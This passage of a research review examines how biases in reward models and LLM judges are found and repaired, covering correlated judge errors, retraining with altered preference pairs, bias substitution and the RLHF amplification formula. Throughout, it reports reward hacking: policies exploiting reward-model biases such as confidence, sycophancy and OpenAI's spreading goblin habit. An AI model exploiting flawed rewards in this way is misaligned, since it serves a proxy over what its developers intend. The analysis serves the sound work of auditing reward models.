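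*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same error, and so overrates models less accurate than itself. In a bias search, if a reward model favoured a common misconception that the judge shared, the search would record the preference as a good quality.

This weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that the choice of judge matters little. It may matter little partly because capable judges tend to make the same mistakes, in which case a second judge would not catch the first one's errors.

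The evidence is indirect because these studies measure agreement between judges, while the search depends on agreement between a judge and a reward model. Skywork fine-tuned its reward model from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the judge, Claude, comes from a different company, which may help. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that ten open reward models differ significantly in the human values they favour, and traced the differences to the language models that developers start from. A judge from the same family as the reward model would presumably share more of its values and so miss more of its biases.

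*BiasScope* validates its candidate biases on questions with objectively correct answers, so it doesn't need a judge to decide what counts as a mistake. It therefore can't validate biases on prompts without a correct answer, such as requests for emotional support or questions about the model's own consciousness, where Skywork-V2-8B had several of its biases.

### Do language models from different makers have the same ideas?

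Using several proposers would help most if each suggested different features. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives reason to doubt that they would. It argues that language models produce strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, though its evidence is now disputed.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three main results of the original hivemind study. That study compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. The re-examination used a stricter baseline of response pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded a similarity score of 0.8, which counts as convergence in the original study. The original study's same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains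 unexplained, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more diverse, which the original researchers had doubted.

Neither study asked for biases of a reward model. The closest evidence comes from *RewardExplainer*, which trained three open models to explain the same targets. After imitating GPT-4o, the three had very similar success rates on each target. For the Llama-based reward model, 31.78% to 33.00% of their reasons passed both tests. Training on the target's feedback raised the rates to 44.44% to 48.44%, so the feedback mattered much more than the choice of proposer. But these rates measure how many reasons are right, and a proposer could score well by repeating a few safe ones. The feedback also only chooses among reasons the proposer has already written, so a feature that none of the three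 would mention could never receive any. All three had learned to write reasons from the same GPT-4o examples.

### Ways to widen the search

The simplest precaution is to keep the proposer from knowing what the search is for. Wang and colleagues did this because they thought the information would push it toward biases described in its training data, but they did not test whether it does. Five of their ten confirmed biases appear to be new, compared with three of the 14 that *BiasScope*'s more explicit prompt produced for Qwen3 8B, but the two searches differ in too many other ways for this to show much about the effect of the prompt. Running the first step with both prompts and comparing the lists would take only a few calls to the proposer. Given Schaeffer and colleagues' result, the comparison could also include a prompt that asks for unusual features.

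Adding proposers from other companies is also cheap, because testing features costs far more than suggesting them. Correlated errors do less harm here than in a panel of judges. Judges who share a mistake can outvote the others, but a search can test every feature that any proposer suggests. If each of three proposers has a 30% chance of naming a given bias, the chance that at least one names it is 66% if they are independent and 30% if they always agree. Real proposers should fall in between.

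The maker's name is only a rough guide to how different two models are. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared nine models from six families by their responses to only five test prompts, so the measured distances are rough. Some Qwen and GPT models were as similar to each other as models from the same family, while Kimi-K2.5 differed most from the rest. They also had one model check another's reasoning for bias, without telling it that any might be present. When the models answered alone, Kimi-K2.5 resisted appeals to majority opinion best, with 87.5% accuracy, but its accuracy was 40% when it reviewed a Qwen model's reasoning. GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four biases, but on flattery it did slightly worse than no checker. Since a model's general strength or novelty doesn't predict its usefulness, a pipeline would have to choose its proposers by the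 confirmed biases each one adds.

Candidates can also come from sources that don't depend on a language model's ideas, such as a reward model's internal features, patterns mined by code, or the reward-guided writing that Pathmanathan and Huang use to find failures without a list of attributes. For low-level features, a list of mechanical edits might be enough. A script could double the spaces, remove the final full stop, change the capital letters or repeat a word in every answer, then record how the score changes. It would have found the preference for triple spaces on all eleven topics without needing a typo to start from. But a script can't propose meaningful features, so it could only supplement a proposer.

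Candidate biases can also come from the language model's behaviour in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) collects the behaviours that a model exploits while it trains against a reward model, together with answers that show them. These candidates matter in practice, but this approach finds them only after training has begun to go wrong, which a search beforehand is meant to prevent.

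It is also unclear how much harm missing a rare feature does. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted four biases in the reward signal for each of two datasets, toward certain words, formats, tones and self-praise. The model learned to exploit the word and self-praise biases on both datasets. In two of the eight combinations it did not exploit the bias, and the paper suggests that the behaviour was too rare there for training to come across it. If so, a search that reads sampled answers concentrates on the features that training would reach first. But the paper also says that more training might have been enough for the model to exploit the bias, and OpenAI's goblins show that an uncommon habit can spread widely before anyone looks into it. Sampling answers from the model that developers are about to train, instead of six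 unrelated ones, would make the samples a better guide to what training will reach.

People can propose candidates as well. In *One Bias After Another*, researchers chose what to measure and found a preference for the style of particular language models. A proposer would struggle to describe such a style, and a rewriter would struggle to add it without changing the whole answer. Christian and colleagues took their candidates from word lists that psychologists had already validated. Human proposals also have gaps, since few people would have thought of triple spaces. But the 200 annotators in Dunlap and colleagues' study noticed that ChatGPT made up facts, which GPT-4o failed to propose, and adding such observations to the first round requires only testing them.

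## Does retraining on the discovered biases help?

A list of confirmed biases is most useful to a developer if it helps to repair the reward model. The standard method starts from a preference pair in which annotators preferred y₊ to y₋. A rewriter adds the discovered feature to y₋, and the label stays the same. The reward model then trains on the altered pair with its usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the feature stops raising the reward because it now appears in rejected answers.

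Suppose a reward model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 1.0, and triple spaces are worth 1.2 points to it. The loss on the original pair is 0.31. Adding triple spaces to the worse answer raises its score to 2.2 and the loss to 0.80. If w is the bonus for the feature and s₊ and s₋ are the scores without it, the loss on the altered pair is

loss = −log σ( s₊ − s₋ − w )

The slope of the loss with respect to w is 1 − σ(s₊ − s₋ − w), which is positive for every value of w. Training therefore pushes the bonus to zero and then below it, because penalizing the feature lowers the loss further. A penalty on triple spaces does no harm, but a penalty on clarifications in brackets, which help some readers, could teach the reward model to mark down good answers. Ordinary preference pairs counteract this as long as some of their better answers have the feature.

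### Three reward models

*RewardExplainer* applies this recipe to three reward models. For each bias on a model's list, GPT-4o rewrote the worse answer in 500 ordinary preference pairs to add the biased feature. A second GPT-4o call compared the two answers in random order. A pair was kept only if the rewritten answer alone had the feature and the other answer was still better. RM-Mistral-7B had six biases, which at 500 pairs each would give 3,000 rewrites, and 775 remained after this check and a length limit. There were 811 pairs left for FsfairX and 528 for Skywork.

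Each reward model was then trained on its altered pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. As a control, a second copy was trained on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. The table shows the scores; higher is better. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to features that mislead reward models and judges, while JudgeBench measures general ability.

| Reward model | Test | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With altered pairs |
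|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| | JudgeBench | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| | JudgeBench | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |
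| | JudgeBench | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

The altered pairs beat the control on both bias tests for all three models. On RewardHackBench, however, most of the improvement came from extra training on ordinary data. This control accounts for 60% of the gain for FsfairX, 71% for RM-Mistral and 60% for Skywork, and the altered pairs added 3.07, 2.48 and 0.41 points respectively. For FsfairX and RM-Mistral, the altered pairs added more on JudgeBiasBench, where ordinary data helped less.

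The RewardHackBench percentages fit a test set of 967 items. At that size, retraining on the altered pairs beat the control by about 30 items for FsfairX, 24 for RM-Mistral and four for Skywork. If the two retrained copies of a model disagreed on 100 items, chance would produce a gap with a standard deviation of ten. By that estimate, the gaps for FsfairX and RM-Mistral are probably real, and the Skywork gap could easily be chance. *RewardExplainer* reports no repeated runs for the reward models.

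On JudgeBench, FsfairX gained 1.72 points, while RM-Mistral lost 1.33 and Skywork lost 0.40. Each change is 11 pairs or fewer out of 620, so it is weak evidence of benefit or harm.

RM-Mistral-7B is the model with the published list of six biases, so its results by category are the most informative.

| RewardHackBench category | Before | Ordinary pairs only | With altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
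| Surface | 81.31 | 86.36 | 83.33 |
| Broken reasoning | 77.86 | 79.29 | 84.29 |
| Sycophancy | 77.62 | 72.38 | 78.57 |
| Off-topic | 47.35 | 69.47 | 74.34 |
| Style | 72.02 | 75.65 | 75.13 |

Of the 82 items the model gained, 61 involved off-topic answers, and ordinary data alone gained 50 items in that category. The six biases include verbosity padding, polished prestige style and assertive decisiveness. Going by their names, they should most closely match the surface and style categories, but the altered pairs did slightly worse than the control there. The altered pairs had their largest advantage over the control on sycophancy, mostly because they avoided the damage from ordinary data, which lowered the sycophancy score of all three reward models.

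Some of the advantage may also come from cleaner labels. Every altered pair had passed GPT-4o's check that the preferred answer was better, whereas the control seems to have used ordinary, unfiltered pairs. Putting the control's pairs through the same check would settle this.

### Two LLM judges

*BiasScope* tried a similar repair on two of its judges. Its proposer took biases from the libraries it had built and inserted them into the worse answers in UltraFeedback. The judges were then trained on the resulting pairs of answers with DPO. Training on such pairs seems to teach a model what to write, so any improvement in its judging would have to carry over from that. The table shows error rates on RewardBench, where lower is better.

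| Judge | Training data | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 35.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| | UltraFeedback | 44.2% | 16.1% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| | UltraFeedback with biases | 35.5% | 5.1% | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 46.0% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| | UltraFeedback | 49.5% | 21.8% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| | UltraFeedback with biases | 48.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

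Training on the unmodified data made both judges worse, while training on the biased version improved them by about one point. *BiasScope* suggests that the original preference labels may mislead training and that inserting biases brings the labels closer to factual correctness. This is plausible if the preferred answers in UltraFeedback tend to be longer and more polished, since adding the same features to the rejected answers would reduce that difference.

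Mistral's overall improvement comes almost entirely from reasoning, where its errors halved, while its safety errors rose from 13.6% to 20.2%. The Llama judge also improved on reasoning but got worse on safety and hard chat. A developer who cares most about safety might well prefer the original judges.

The test set is not independent either, because *BiasScope* found its biases by studying the judges' mistakes on RewardBench and then tested the retrained judges on the same benchmark. The training pairs came from elsewhere, but the choice of biases was already tailored to the test. Length may also explain much of the gain. Inserting biases made answers about 31% longer in the earlier experiment, so training against them would teach a judge to favor long answers less, and length bias was in the library from the start.

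### What an improved score confirms

Both experiments give some support to the discovered biases as a group. If none of the listed biases were real, the altered pairs should have worked about as well as ordinary data, apart from any effect of cleaner labels or longer answers.

The results do not confirm any single bias. A falsely identified bias does little damage in retraining, because adding a harmless feature to the worse answer leaves it worse, so the pair is still labeled correctly. A list that was one-third false could therefore produce a similar gain. Leaving out one bias at a time would show which ones matter, but measuring effects this small would take many training runs.

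The benchmarks are also a poor test of whether the search found new biases, because they mostly cover failures that researchers had already named. Better resistance to sycophancy is little evidence that RM-Mistral rewards made-up confidence figures. The most useful missing control would apply the same retraining recipe to features from a published checklist, such as length, flattery and bold text. If that worked equally well, the search would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

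Measuring R(A) for each discovered feature before and after retraining would be more direct and need little beyond the test pairs from the search. Neither *RewardExplainer* nor *BiasScope* reports this comparison for its retrained models.

Wang and colleagues did no retraining, so their study doesn't show whether the ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B are easy to remove. The closest result comes from *RewardExplainer*, where the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model gained the least of the three models.

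### Repairs that start from a list

Several other repair methods from 2026 need somebody to name the bias first. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of answers that differ in style, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the internal features that respond to the difference, and suppresses those features while the reward model scores. It requires no retraining and raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the part of the reward model that turns its internal state into a score. It chooses a different correction for each dataset, but from predefined attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text, and leaves open whether its method would work on other biases.

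A search for biases could supply the kind of contrast that *SteerRM* needs as input, because each confirmed feature comes with a set of test pairs. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), the industry's usual remedy is to collect more preference data and discard pairs that show unwanted biases. A list of discovered biases would also help with this filtering, since people can only discard pairs for showing a bias if they know to look for it.

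### A bias that moves somewhere else

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues audited. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

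The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. With λ at 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Length and confidence tend to occur together, and once longer answers no longer earned more reward, training exploited confidence instead.

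However, the penalty was severe. At λ = 4, a 300-token answer loses 12 points, about four times the strength of the strongest bias on Wang and colleagues' final list. Retraining that only removes a preference might cause a smaller shift.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed collection of answers can't show whether a repair removed a bias, moved it elsewhere, or overcorrected and made the reward worse. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because a language model trained on the repaired reward will write answers that differ from those in the collection. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to certify success.

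*RewardExplainer* and *BiasScope* also rely on fixed collections, and neither trains a language model against a repaired reward model or judge. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair with at least two starting models, either by training them or by choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled answers. The tester would then record changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and could add the features confirmed by a bias search.

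### Will training ever reach the bias?

Some real biases may need no repair. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model may never learn a feature that is very far from its usual writing. A standard result about RLHF, which Lamparth and colleagues restate, helps to show when this applies. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal end point is then

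π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of writing answer y. If a feature adds R(A) to the score of every answer, training multiplies the odds of seeing it by exp(R(A)/β). This fits the argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that optimisation amplifies a bias in the learned reward but does not create it.

Praise for vigilance appeared in 33.1% of the sampled answers about conspiracy theories and had a bias strength of 0.56. With β = 1 for simplicity, the formula raises its share to about 46%. Triple spaces have about twice the bias strength, at 1.16, but if they started in one answer per million, the formula would raise their share to about three per million.

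Lamparth and colleagues used a weaker penalty, β = 0.02, which at face value would multiply the odds of triple spaces by about 10²⁵ and put them in nearly every answer. Real training runs don't reach that end point, because they can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If triple spaces start in one answer per million and a run samples 100,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that none contain them. So a feature's frequency in the model's answers may matter more than its bias strength, and a developer with a long list of biases could repair the common features first.

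Rare features can become common, though. In the goblin case, OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, and those answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning, making the model more likely to use the same words again. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

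OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data, rather than trying to retrain the reward with altered pairs. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. Its account gives no figures for a model that started training after the changes.
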